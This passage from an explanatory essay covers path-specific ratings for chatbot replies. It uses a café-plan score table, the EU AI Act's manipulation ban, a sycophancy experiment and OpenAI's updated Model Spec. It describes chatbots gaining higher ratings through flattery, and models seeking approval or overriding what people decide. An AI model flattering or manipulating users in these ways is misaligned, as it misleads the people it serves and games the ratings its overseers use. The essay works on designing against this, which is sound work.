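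Designers who are calculating a path-specific rating need to compare one chatbot reply with another, because the chatbot cannot give the user a friend or a web search instead. The conflict experiments come closest to this, since both groups talked to a chatbot and only its manner differed. A plain reply would make a better default than one that condemns the user, because condemnation would lower the mood that the designers fill in. The comparisons with strangers, web searches and waiting lists help designers decide whether to offer the chatbot at all.

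For that decision, the right comparison may change as more people use chatbots. Tappin suggests, for example, that a friend someone would once have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot. Surveys and diaries could show what people have stopped doing, but memories are unreliable, and digital records don't cover what happens offline.

Laws against manipulation also need a baseline for comparison. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Tappin could not find a definition of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines. It might mean using no AI, a different version of the same AI, or another source of information. The ban applies even without intent, so a company that had removed its chatbot's incentive to influence people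 could still break the law through a harmful side effect.

### Which arrows to keep

A useful assistant has to change people's beliefs, as the toy signalling games showed. The café example shows what happens as the designers protect more of the user's state:

| Held at its default value | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 10 |
| Mood | 6 | 7 |
| Mood and opinion of the plan | 6 | 4 |
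| Mood, opinion and knowledge | 4 | 4 |

Protecting mood and opinion gives the result the designers want. Protecting knowledge as well leaves the chatbot with no reason to mention the rent.

But when the plan is good, protecting opinion completely means the chatbot gets no credit for giving the user a justified belief that it is good. Suppose the chatbot goes through the figures and correctly shows that the café should make money. The user has learned something useful and has good grounds for thinking the plan is sound. If the designers hold both mood and opinion fixed, the reply scores 6, because the 3 points for the justified conclusion do not count. If they count the part of the change in opinion that comes from evidence, it scores 9, while empty praise still scores 4.

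This requires separating the reply's effect on opinion through its facts and reasons from its effect through flattery, insistence or a confident tone. Yang and Yeung show that researchers can do this in a controlled case. They give a language model two versions of the same disagreement from a user, which differ only in the stated reliability of the source. Probability theory determines how far the model should change its answer in each version. It gives no such answer for a conversation about a café, so somebody would have to judge how far each argument should move a reasonable person.

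Designers could avoid some of this by having a second model restate each reply with the same facts in a plain tone, and having users rate only the restated version. Flattery would then not improve the original chatbot's ratings, and nobody would have to measure the user's mood. This resembles the proposed HIV trial that would repackage one drug to match another's pill count. Unlike a path-specific rating, this method also ignores people's reasonable liking for a friendly tone. It also wouldn't prevent a chatbot from misleading people through its choice of facts.

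The companies' written rules for their models also distinguish between kinds of influence. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of its rules, organised around five values. One is supporting human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". Another is honesty, including about the model's actions and uncertainty.

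According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI wants neither a model that aims for immediate approval nor one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. The model may consider how someone would respond to relevant information or more time to think, and may raise those points with them. It should not treat its forecast of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made.

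These can be read as rules about paths, though OpenAI does not present them as causal rules. A reply may influence a person by giving them information to reflect on for themselves, but the model is not supposed to treat approval as a goal in itself. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is harder to read this way because, as Mowshowitz describes it, it emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI relies more on rules of action.

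One of OpenAI's examples is a person about to send an angry email that they might later regret. The chatbot can point this out and leave the decision to them. If the advice works, it may be partly because it calms the person down. A rating that held their mood fixed would give the chatbot no credit for this calming effect, so designers who want this kind of help must also leave open at least one path through mood.
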